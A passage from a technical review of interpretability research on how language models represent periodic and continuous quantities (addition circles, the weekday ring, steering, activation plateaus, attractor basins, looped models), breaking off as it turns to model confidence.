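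In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 feed-forward network of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups. When the model adds numbers, each group computes the sum on a circle of one period. Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that switching off these neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that network, cut accuracy on addition from about 94% to 23.6%.

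The same neurons are active when the model answers a question such as "Which month is six months after August?" Feucht and colleagues moved part of the activation from such month questions into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum from the month question (6 + 8 = 14 in this example) or that sum plus 100. The model evidently converts August to 8, adds 6, and then converts 14 to February.

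The researchers also trained probes for the circles on addition problems alone, then used them to change the sum while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved towards the intended values, but only after they made the circles ten times their normal size, so Goodfire calls the account incomplete. The circles clearly influence the answer, but at their normal size something else in the activations may matter as much. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen the circles, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that those at layer 18 were cleaner in fine-tuned versions of the model.

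### Periodic structure without usable geometry

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly many models' vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 vary at each period. They found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every transformer they examined, in networks of other designs and in classical word embeddings. The same spikes appeared even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

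A spike at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a classifier can recover a number's last digit. In an invented example, a model represents each number by a single value, its last digit plus the number formed by its other digits, so 347 becomes 34 + 7 = 41. As the numbers count up, this value repeatedly rises by nine and falls back by eight, which produces a strong spike at period 10. But 338 and 329 also become 41, and no classifier could recover the last digit from this value more than 11% of the time, when guessing gives 10%. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a linear probe for the remainder needs some periodic signal, but that even an arbitrarily strong signal can leave the probe close to chance.

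They found the same gap in trained networks. They trained several network designs, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then trained linear probes to predict each number's remainder after division by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. It scored about 0 for an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10. In the LSTM, the representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much in the relevant directions that the groups for the ten digits overlapped. Adding residual connections like a transformer's largely fixed this.

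The training text matters as well. Fu and colleagues altered the text in several ways and retrained the transformer each time.

| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
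| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The Fourier spikes were almost identical in all these conditions. The readable geometry evidently depends on which words and other numbers appear near each number, while the spikes require only the numbers' overall frequencies in the text.

Transformers trained on addition also gave different results depending on whether each number fit into one token. Those that learned to add numbers of up to nine digits had to split each number into three-digit tokens, so every output token was a sum modulo 1,000. Their vectors developed both the spikes and remainders that probes could read. When every number fit into one token, the model did not have to work with remainders. The spikes then varied from run to run, and the probes stayed near chance.

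These results weaken any claim that rests on a Fourier plot alone, but they do little to weaken the addition studies, because those also changed the activations and measured the answers. The difference in geometry may also affect later learning. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their transformers to add six- and nine-digit numbers, the one trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly replaced numbers. The random replacement had also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the readable remainders may not be the only cause of the faster learning.

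## Is the weekday circle a continuous variable?

The days of the week form the best-known circle in language models. The average activations for the seven days lie around it in calendar order, so the angle might be a continuous variable, with a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday standing for midnight between the two days. This interpretation combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

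| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the values in order? | Distances between the centroids |
| Do activations occupy the space between the values? | Individual activations from varied text |
| Do positions in between stand for intermediate values? | Prompts with known intermediate values, and steering that produces such values |
| Does the model use the position? | Changing the position during a task and checking the answer |

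### Discovery of the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circle without searching for weekdays specifically. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed roughly the same way in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, because an SAE is likely to cover a two-dimensional feature with many similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from each group alone and applied PCA.

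"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century among 1,000 groups of features from GPT-2. All three ranked in the top 28 on a score for shapes that are hard to break into simpler features. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the group was active, so the full shape was more like a cone.

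Engels and colleagues noticed that the seven days formed a heptagon with nothing between its corners. To test whether other phrases would fall in the gaps, they plotted Mistral's layer 30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in the plane of the seven days. The early phrases lay nearer the previous day and the late phrases nearer the next. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, but their evidence was a plot. They did not measure the shifts or make a comparison with phrases unrelated to time.

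### A smooth curve through seven points

The fullest case for treating the circle as a curve comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, a May 2026 paper by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer, which gave seven centroids. They then joined the centroids with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through each one.

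They built a second curve from the model's answers. Each answer is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two answers p and q is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for answers with nothing in common. The average answers also form a loop, because Llama gives more probability to the neighbours of its chosen day than to distant days. Goodfire, the company behind the paper, describes them as seven clusters in a rough circle.

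Wurgaft and colleagues then compared the two curves in three ways, for weekdays and for three other concepts. In each cell below, the first number is for the curve through the activations and the second is for straight lines.

| Concept | Correlation with distances between answers | Unnaturalness of answers while steering | Match to the activations that produce natural answers (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
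| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The correlations show that the days have the same order and similar spacing in the activations as in the answers. The order probably comes from word statistics, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months of the year. But the correlations provide little evidence about the gaps between days, because the splines interpolated the points compared there. If the days formed a regular heptagon in both the activations and the answers, smooth curves through the corners would give a correlation close to 1 even if the model never produced an activation between two days.

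For the second comparison, the researchers moved the activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint the non-day tokens together were sometimes more probable than any single day. The straight line passes through the middle, as it does on the four-cell ring. If the days form a regular heptagon, the midpoint between two days three steps apart is only 0.22 radii from the centre.

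To score each route, the researchers measured how far each answer p was from the nearest point q on the curve of natural answers, using

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and totalled the results. The curved route scored much better, but the comparison was not quite even. On the curved route, the researchers changed only the 64 leading principal components of the activation, while on the straight route they replaced the whole activation and so discarded everything else it held about the prompt. Some of the difference may come from that.

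The third comparison avoids this problem. The researchers chose a path along the curve of natural answers and searched for activations that would produce it, changing only 32 components. The search began from a straight line but ended closer to the curve through the centroids. This is decent evidence that the curved route, rather than the straight one, produces natural answers at that layer.

Layer 28 is close to the output, though, and the last token there holds the answer Llama is about to give. A point between two centroids may therefore mean only that the next word could be either "Tuesday" or "Wednesday". Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly, and say that the more interesting cases involve intermediate quantities the model computes.

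### Steering near the input and near the output

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested the continuous reading in *Spokes, not a Ring*, an October 2026 paper. They fitted the same kind of spline, but to 20 sentence templates that don't ask for a weekday, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At the point where they measured the response, the seven days together had about 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the questions Wurgaft and colleagues used.

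Moving the activation at the weekday's token around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 made the output at the end of the sentence change in jumps. A step made little difference near a day and a large difference between days. Steering at layer 28 instead changed the output much more smoothly. The jumps developed gradually, with the contrast between the effects of steps near days and steps between days growing from layer 3 to layer 31.

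The researchers then measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate at layer 28 changes for a tiny change in each coordinate at layer 2. The numbers below compare the sensitivity at points between days with the sensitivity at the days themselves.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 times | 1.12 times |
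| Mistral 7B | 6.68 times | 1.30 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 times | 1.01 times |

In Llama, the regions of low sensitivity extend outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. The effect is large for movement along the ring but modest overall, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring.

Earlier work found that activations from real inputs tend to lie where small changes to them have little effect, so seven such regions suggest seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies activations from real inputs. Whether these regions act as attractors is a separate question.

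A simpler explanation is that the jumps reflect the output vocabulary, which has seven names for days and none for anything in between. To check this, the researchers removed 14 weekday tokens from the output. The jumps shrank but did not disappear, and the tokens whose scores showed the most regular sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays. The vocabulary therefore explains part of the effect.

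The choice of prompts does not explain why the two papers disagree. When Gupta and colleagues used the questions from the earlier paper, they again found jumps at the weekday's token at layer 2 and smooth changes at the answer position at layer 28. Steering at the weekday's token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the answer position never worked before layer 18, but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The weekday's token holds the day named in the question, and the answer position later holds the day in the answer, so a smooth response at one position doesn't conflict with jumps at the other.

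### Whether activations fall between the days

Neural activity covers the whole head-direction ring because the animal's head passes through every angle. Text contains only seven names for days, so any activations between the seven weekday positions on the circle would have to come from the surrounding words.

To look for such activations, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and analysed the rest. At first, the gaps looked full because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, close to the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days.

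The researchers then made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removes any shift that the preceding words apply equally to all the days, but not a rotation around the ring, which moves days on opposite sides in opposite directions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points separated into seven clusters. Even if all the remaining scatter ran along the ring, it would typically amount to about 13°, half the distance from one day to the midpoint between it and the next.

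An activation might also fall between two days if the model assigns some probability to each. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," with five degrees of preference between the two days, and read Llama's layer 28 activation at the final full stop. If the model averaged the two days, a sentence that gave Monday and Wednesday equal weight would produce an activation pointing at Tuesday.

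When the candidate days were two or three days apart, the activations instead formed two groups, each aligned with one of those days. As the stated preference weakened, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring. When the sentence favoured both days equally, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when it committed to one day. Their angle hardly changed and stayed about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke. Once the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of activations aligned with that day.

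Centroids alone would have hidden this, because the average of a Monday group and a Wednesday group does point at Tuesday.

The pattern held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, which placed the activations closer to the centre. For neighbouring days, however, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly. The uncertainty test is therefore weakest for the gaps between neighbouring days, where the web excerpts provide better evidence.

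### Whether the angle encodes the time of day

If position on the ring represented the time of the week, each step of about 51° would cover 24 hours. An event at 11 p.m. on Monday would lie nearly halfway from Monday to Tuesday, and one at 1 a.m. that same day would lie nearly halfway back to Sunday.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}," using 22 clock times. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. On a weekly clock, 6.3° would represent about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

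Llama does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours fell outside the plane of the weekdays. The first principal component followed the clock time and lay at 88° to that plane. Day and hour thus behave like two variables with nearly separate subspaces, much as the five hidden processes did in the small transformers that Shai and colleagues studied.

A steering experiment tested whether the small shift within the plane affects the model's predictions. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 written forms of clock times. If the circle were a weekly clock, moving the weekday's activation halfway to a neighbouring day should change the predicted hour by 12. The move changed it by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

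The researchers then took the direction that separates late from early, removed the part that ran along the ring, and made an equally large change along what remained. This moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, depending on the sign. Steering can therefore change the prediction, so the null result isn't due to a fixed prediction. The choice of layer is also unlikely to explain the null result, because the researchers steered at every layer from 2 to 28.

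This experiment is the clearest evidence against the continuous reading because it doesn't depend on how one interprets low sensitivity. It rules out only time of day as the meaning of points between weekdays, but that is the most obvious thing for them to represent.

### Whether the model adds days on the circle

A model could still use the circle without using the gaps. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They found the circle within the five leading principal components at the weekday's token, moved the activation to another day's place on it, and set everything else in the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried many angles and distances from the centre in Mistral's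 layer 5. The angle determined which day the model treated as the starting point.

These models evidently get the starting day from its position on the circle, but that doesn't show that they add by rotating around it. GPT-2 also has the circle, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, when guessing would give about 7.

Feucht and colleagues looked for the addition itself in Llama 3.1 8B. They searched the last token's activation for small subspaces whose contents could be swapped between two prompts with a predictable effect. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, one eight-dimensional subspace held the starting day and another held the number of days to add. Swapping either one gave the expected answer more than 98% of the time. Just after that network, swapping a third subspace changed the answer just as reliably.

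A rotation around the weekday circle would require the circle to be present where the addition happens. Probes found the circle at the weekday's own token in every layer, but could not reliably find it at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs. The layer 18 network instead does the ordinary addition described earlier, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

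Llama's mistakes fit this account. With days numbered from Monday as 1 and months from January as 1, its accuracy fell as the sum passed each full cycle. Rotation would treat all days alike, so questions that pass from Sunday to Monday would be no harder than others.

| Sum | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 95% | 100% |
| Within the second cycle | 88% | 68% |
| Within the third cycle | 25% | 31% |

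The table is only suggestive, because larger sums also tend to involve counting further, which could make rotation less accurate too. The transfer of month questions into addition problems, described earlier, is stronger evidence. Llama produced the correct sum for 63% of the questions it had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum back into a month.

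The account fits weekdays less well than months or hours. When sums from weekday questions were moved into addition problems, the answers came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5. Yet steering weekday answers worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday day 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this numbering, though they show that the same addition neurons matter for weekday answers. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how later layers convert a sum into a day. Other models may use the circle more directly.

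### Curves with real values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept and so may be unusually likely to form separate states. Their results don't show that the curves for colour, temperature or age also have empty gaps. In Wurgaft and colleagues' work, the age curve passes through 91 centroids, for ages 10 to 100, so a much smaller part of it comes from interpolation than in the weekday ring. Distance along the curve also had its largest advantage over straight-line distance for ages, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.36 respectively.

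Smooth steering alone does not show that the weekday circle is a continuous variable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* treats smooth movement between centroids, including the one for Wednesday, as evidence that a manifold influences behaviour. This movement does show that position matters, but a gradual change from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" does not require a state in between. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, goes further by sampling points all along a fitted curve. It steers the model to each point and checks that the output is a valid instance of the concept and that the samples together cover the concept's full range. A point halfway between two days passes the first check if the model writes "Tuesday", so passing does not show that intermediate positions have intermediate meanings.

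Ages and temperatures allow a stricter test, because they have real values between those used to fit the curve. An analyst could fit the age curve without any prompts about people aged 40 to 44, then mark where 42 should fall. If the curve is continuous in the relevant sense, activations from new prompts about 42-year-olds should land near that mark, and steering the model to the mark should make it act as though the person were 42. To show that the model uses the position for more than choosing its next word, the analyst should steer in an early layer and ask a question whose answer depends on the age but isn't the age itself, such as the person's birth year.

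## Which attractor claims carry over to transformers

A manifold is a shape that population states form, whereas calling it an attractor is a claim about how those states change over time. If head-direction cells only relayed a signal from a compass outside the brain, their activity would still trace a ring, but it would stop when the compass was removed. In a ring attractor, connections between the cells keep the activity on the ring. He and colleagues describe the standard model, in which a localised "bump" of activity stays at its last position when the input disappears.

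### Six predictions and the evidence from sleep

The SPUD paper lists six predictions of the attractor account and tests them on mouse recordings. Two of these, equal spacing and inputs that push along the manifold, matter mainly for networks that integrate, which here means updating the heading by adding up head turns.

| Prediction | Evidence from head-direction cells |
|---|---|
| Matching topology: the manifold has the same shape as the variable | The states form a ring |
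| Equal spacing: equal changes in the variable cover equal distances on the manifold | Distance along the ring closely follows the measured head angle |
| Self-sustained states: activity stays on the manifold without outside input | The same ring appears in REM sleep |
| Return after disturbance: states off the manifold move back to it | In REM sleep, states off the ring tend to move towards it |
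| No drift: no position on the manifold draws the activity in | In REM sleep, the activity visits all headings about equally |
| Inputs that push along the manifold | Indirect evidence from the speed of movement in REM sleep |

The waking ring is weak evidence for an attractor, because the animal's head always points in one direction and the senses could impose the ring. During sleep, the mouse gets no sensory information about its heading, so a population that only relayed outside signals would lose the ring. But in REM sleep the ring was almost identical to the waking one, so the brain must generate it internally. The recordings don't show whether the thalamus does this alone or depends on other areas.

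During sleep, researchers can also study how the states move when the animal's behaviour isn't driving them. SPUD's developers divided the state space into small regions and averaged the movements into and out of each one. The average movement was small on the ring, where movements in the two directions largely cancelled, and larger off it, where the average mostly pointed back towards the ring. The developers had to rely on natural fluctuations because they had no way to push the activity off the ring themselves.

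The evidence about inputs comes from how fast the decoded angle wandered during REM sleep. In one mouse, it typically moved about 19° in a tenth of a second. In a matching model with independent noise in each cell, it moved only 3° or 4° in the same time, because nearly all such noise pushes the activity off the ring rather than along it. A noisy input that pushes along the ring would explain the faster movement.

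In non-REM sleep, the ring became a cone. The angle around the cone still represented heading, while the distance from the tip varied with the population's overall firing rate. The same model circuit could produce the cone when its overall input rose and fell, so the absence of a ring in a barcode doesn't rule out a ring attractor.

Grid cells provide similar but weaker evidence. Gardner and colleagues found a torus in most of their sleep recordings, but the stricter test by Ivshina and colleagues confirmed it in fewer than half.

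### Why a torus does not identify the circuit

Di Sarra and colleagues simulated grid cells that formed a torus without any connections to one another. A feedforward circuit, where signals pass from the inputs to the cells but not among the cells, could in principle do the same if its inputs gave all the cells aligned maps. Learning aligned maps without connections between cells may be harder.

*Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (Benas, Fernandez and Kropff, 2024) simulated 100 grid cells that learned their maps from 225 inputs, each active around one place. It compared four patterns of fixed connections among the grid cells: a torus, a ring, a stripe with two ends, and no connections. Without connections, the maps did not align and the population activity formed a sheet with an edge.

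All three connected patterns usually produced a torus. The barcodes matched a torus's counts in 82 of 100 runs with ring wiring and 76 of 100 with torus wiring. A one-dimensional circuit can therefore produce a two-dimensional manifold, because the inputs also shape the activity. Benas and colleagues call this a flexible attractor.

Transposing the data made it possible to recover the wiring. Each point then represented one cell's firing map instead of the population's activity at one moment. Ring wiring gave a single loop in 86% of runs, and stripe wiring gave no loop in 97%. Torus wiring gave two loops in 96% of runs, but the void that a torus encloses appeared in only 27%, probably because 100 points are too few to detect it reliably.

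Researchers can read a transformer's wiring from its weights. They can also push an activation off a manifold and watch what happens to it, which is a more direct test for an attractor than anything in the sleep recordings.

### How fragile continuous attractors are

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, define a continuous attractor by two conditions. Every state on the manifold must be a fixed point, meaning that the dynamics leave it unchanged, and states near the manifold must move towards it. Their simplest example has two cells that inhibit each other:

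rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + [1 − wx₂]₊

rate of change of x₂ = −x₂ + [1 − wx₁]₊

The brackets mean that a negative value counts as zero. When w = 1, every state on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. At (0.8, 0.2), for example, the first cell changes at a rate of −0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 0. If a disturbance raises both cells equally, 86% of it disappears in one unit of time. If it raises one cell and lowers the other by the same amount, the disturbance persists. The difference between the cells can therefore store any value from −1 to 1.

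This memory depends on w being exactly 1. At w = 0.99, the difference shrinks by 1% per unit of time, and only the state with equal activity is stable. At w = 1.01, the difference grows until one cell silences the other, which leaves two stable states. Almost any small change to a continuous attractor has a similar effect, so brains and trained networks are unlikely to contain exact ones.

In the short term, however, the stored difference stays nearly correct. After ten units of time, it is only about 10% too small or too large, and a disturbance off the line has long since disappeared. Ságodi and colleagues show that, in general, if states return to the manifold much faster than they move along it, a small change to the network leaves a nearby attracting manifold of the same shape, with slow drift along it. After a time t, the average memory error is at most t times the fastest drift speed.

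On a ring, the state either drifts to a stable point or keeps circling. Unstable points lie between the stable ones. When Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to a six-cell model of the fly's head-direction circuit, between 2 and 12 fixed points remained.

In one set of experiments, recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, were trained to remember or update an angle. The solutions examined contained a slow manifold that matched the variable, usually a ring with separate fixed points. Networks that were equally accurate over the 256 time steps used in training could differ greatly in how much they eventually forgot. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), a recurrent network trained to remember a target's position closely approximated a continuous attractor, with a maximum drift speed of about 0.001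 or less. Artificial networks can evidently learn approximate continuous attractors when the task and architecture favor them.

The practical question for a transformer is therefore how much faster a disturbance off the manifold fades than a shift along it. If drift along the manifold takes a thousand steps to matter, it is harmless in a network with 32 layers.

### Depth and generated tokens as time

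The six predictions assume that a state changes over time. In a transformer, time could mean either the sequence of layers or the sequence of generated tokens.

| Prediction | Test across layers | Test across generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Matching topology | Compare the manifold's shape from layer to layer | Compare its shape at successive tokens |
| Equal spacing | Measure distances between centroids for equal steps of the variable | Check that spacing stays equal as the text continues |
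| Self-sustained states | Block attention after an early layer and read the variable later | Block attention to the words that gave the value and read it at later tokens |
| Return after disturbance | Push an activation off the manifold and measure its distance in later layers | Push it at one token and measure the distance at later tokens |
| No drift | Push it along the manifold and see whether the shift lasts | Add neutral text and see whether the value moves towards favoured values |
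| Inputs that push along the manifold | Compare what each layer adds with the manifold's direction | Add evidence of a known size and measure the movement |

A transformer's layers are only loosely comparable to a brain circuit, because each layer has its own weights. No single rule is applied repeatedly, so activations have no fixed points in the strict sense. Researchers can still test whether the difference between two activations shrinks or persists across layers. They should measure it relative to the length of the vectors, because that length usually grows from layer to layer. Persistence alone is weak evidence of an attractor, since the residual stream carries a value forward unless a later layer overwrites it.

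A transformer uses the same weights to generate every token, and each chosen token becomes part of the next input. But the model also keeps a cache of keys and values, the vectors that attention heads use to find and copy information from earlier tokens. These vectors don't change as the text grows, so if a text gives someone's age, the model can look it up 500 tokens later without having kept it active in between.

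Persistence across tokens is therefore much weaker evidence than persistence in sleep. To approximate sleep as closely as possible, a researcher could block attention to the words that gave the age and let the model continue with text that doesn't mention it. If later tokens still contained the age, the model would have to be passing it from one token to the next. The model might still be doing this by repeated copying, so the researcher would also need to test for return and drift.

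A continuous variable in a transformer may not need an attractor. For example, attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimate the character count from scratch at every token, so the model doesn't have to preserve the previous count.

### Activation plateaus across layers

The closest evidence that transformer activations return after a disturbance is the activation plateau, a region where small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved activations after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed at first, then switched abruptly at a boundary. Untrained models had none of these regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size.

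Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, investigated where the plateaus come from in GPT-2 Large. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token, moved that token's activation gradually from one prompt's value to the other's, and computed

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x is the resulting activation in a later layer, and A and B are the activations there for the two original prompts. A straight rise from 0 to 1 would mean that later layers preserve the intermediate positions. For some pairs, d instead stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1. The plateaus became flatter with each additional layer. Holding the feed-forward networks' outputs constant removed them, while doing the same to the attention outputs had little effect.

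Disturbances fade on these plateaus, as an attractor account predicts. But a small step towards the other prompt's activation also fades, and on a continuous attractor a step towards another value should last. The plateaus therefore look like discrete attractors. The weekday ring gave a similar result, with low sensitivity around each of the seven days. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found prompt pairs for which d rose almost in a straight line. Future work could check whether such pairs tend to name neighbouring values of a quantity.

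The size of a plateau depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated layer 2 activations towards various directions in six models and recorded the angle at which the response near the output passed a threshold. They compared pure directions for concepts such as wealth and gender with mixtures of two such directions. If α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the pure directions, the angle α for a mixture satisfied

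(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where φ sets the proportions of the mixture. With p = 2, the model would have no special sensitivity to the pure directions. Random directions gave a p of about 2, and the concept directions about 2.3. The difference is modest. If two concept directions have the same threshold, p = 2.3 means that the sine of the angle for an even mixture is only about 5% larger.

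This result fits the idea that later layers suppress interference more than meaningful changes. An approximate continuous attractor would also preserve changes along some directions and suppress changes along others. But small changes along the concept directions also had little effect, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test whether a shift along a curved manifold lasts.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations to other points in a plot of their principal components and followed them through later layers. It reports attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, with effects that varied by layer and new position. Even a complete return to the average path would not indicate a continuous attractor, because it would erase the differences in activation that encode the variable's value.

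### Basins around natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, make the most detailed case for attractors in ordinary transformers. They drew a circle through two natural activations, passed the points on it through several layers, and measured how much the layers spread neighbouring points apart. The points bunched together around each activation and spread out in between, which forms a barrier between two basins.

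Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones usually shared one basin. Given one natural pair and one artificial pair from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, barrier height alone could identify the natural pair at least 94% of the time.

The basins also help predict the effects of steering. When steering English text towards Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the steering strength so that each token landed at the lowest point of the next basin. On text outside the tuning data, 6.6% of predictions were non-Chinese with this method, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength.

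These are discrete basins, but most of the comparisons were between unrelated tokens, between different languages, or between refusing and complying, which one would expect a model to keep apart. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, may lie on a low-dimensional manifold. A continuous attractor could exist within one of these basins, and their experiments would not have detected it.

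### Persistence during text generation

Finlayson and colleagues also moved a single activation into the refusal basin at the start of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answer to "Why is the sky blue?" The model refused, and the activations at later tokens stayed in the refusal basin without further steering. This resembles a self-sustained state, but the first words of the refusal also become part of the model's input and make further refusal likely. To separate the two explanations, researchers could steer the first activation but replace the words it produces with the opening of a normal answer.

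*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) treats each generated token as one step of the dynamics and proposes two separate basins, one for correct answers and one for hallucinated ones, rather than a continuum of attractors. Interventions at layer 20 turned correct answers into hallucinations in 58% to 67% of cases, depending on the step. They turned hallucinations into correct answers in at most 29% of cases, against a baseline of 10%. The paper attributes this difference to a deeper hallucination basin, but it may simply be easier to break a correct answer than to repair a wrong one.

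### Fixed points in looped models

Looped language models are a better place to look for attractors because they apply the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on mathematics questions. In three of them, each layer in the block quickly approached its own fixed point, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

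The three that settled all use input injection, which feeds the original input into the block again on every loop. In simplified form, the update is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + a nonlinear part

where x is the looped state, e is the input, and A and B are matrices. Suppose that A were simply the number 0.5 and there were no nonlinear part. After ten loops, only 0.1% of the starting state would remain, and x would have settled very close to 2Be. The input would determine the final state almost completely.

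Blayney and colleagues measured the largest absolute eigenvalue of A at between 0.45 and 0.52 in three models converted from ordinary transformers. An approximate continuous attractor would need the full update to have an eigenvalue close to 1 along the manifold and smaller ones in other directions. The measurements suggest rapid forgetting, although the nonlinear part of the update could still preserve some directions.

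A looped model's fixed points could still form a manifold. If researchers varied the temperature stated in a prompt, the fixed points might trace a smooth curve, and the loop would undo a push off the curve. But it would also undo a push along the curve, because the prompt would still give the original temperature. A return after a disturbance is therefore not enough to identify a continuous attractor. A complete test should treat the cached keys and values as part of the state, along with the activations, as *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) does.

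Some looped states circle or drift instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues found this for only about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn, one of the models that settled, although the figure depends on thresholds they chose by eye. A circling state would produce a loop in a barcode, but its angle might represent only the number of passes completed. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that such motion may contribute to the computation or may be only a slow disturbance that has not yet died out.

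### A test for a continuous attractor

The evidence favours discrete basins in ordinary transformers and input-dependent fixed points in looped ones. It does not establish a continuous attractor in either, but the experiments mostly compared separate tokens or behaviours. Experiments on a continuous quantity, such as a person's age, would be a fairer test for continuous attractors.

Researchers could move the activation for a 42-year-old a quarter of a year along the age curve and, in a separate test, the same distance off the curve. The step along the curve has to be shorter than a year because a full year would reach the activation for 43, which could be a discrete state of its own.

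| Step along the curve | Step off the curve | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts | Fades | Approximate continuous attractor |
| Fades | Fades | Discrete attractor, or correction towards a value still present in the text |
| Lasts | Lasts | No attractor |

If both steps fade, blocking attention to the stated age and repeating the test would help to separate the two explanations.

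## Tracking confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three quantities in a language model: how concentrated its next-token distribution is, how likely its answer is to be correct, and how sure it says it is. Suppose a user asks two models for the capital of Australia. One gives "Sydney" a probability of 95%, so its distribution is concentrated, but its answer is wrong. The other splits its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "The", the start of "The capital is Canberra", so its distribution is more spread out, but it will be right either way. If the user then asks how sure they are, both models might reply "90%".

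| Quantity | How to measure it | Why it matters for safety |
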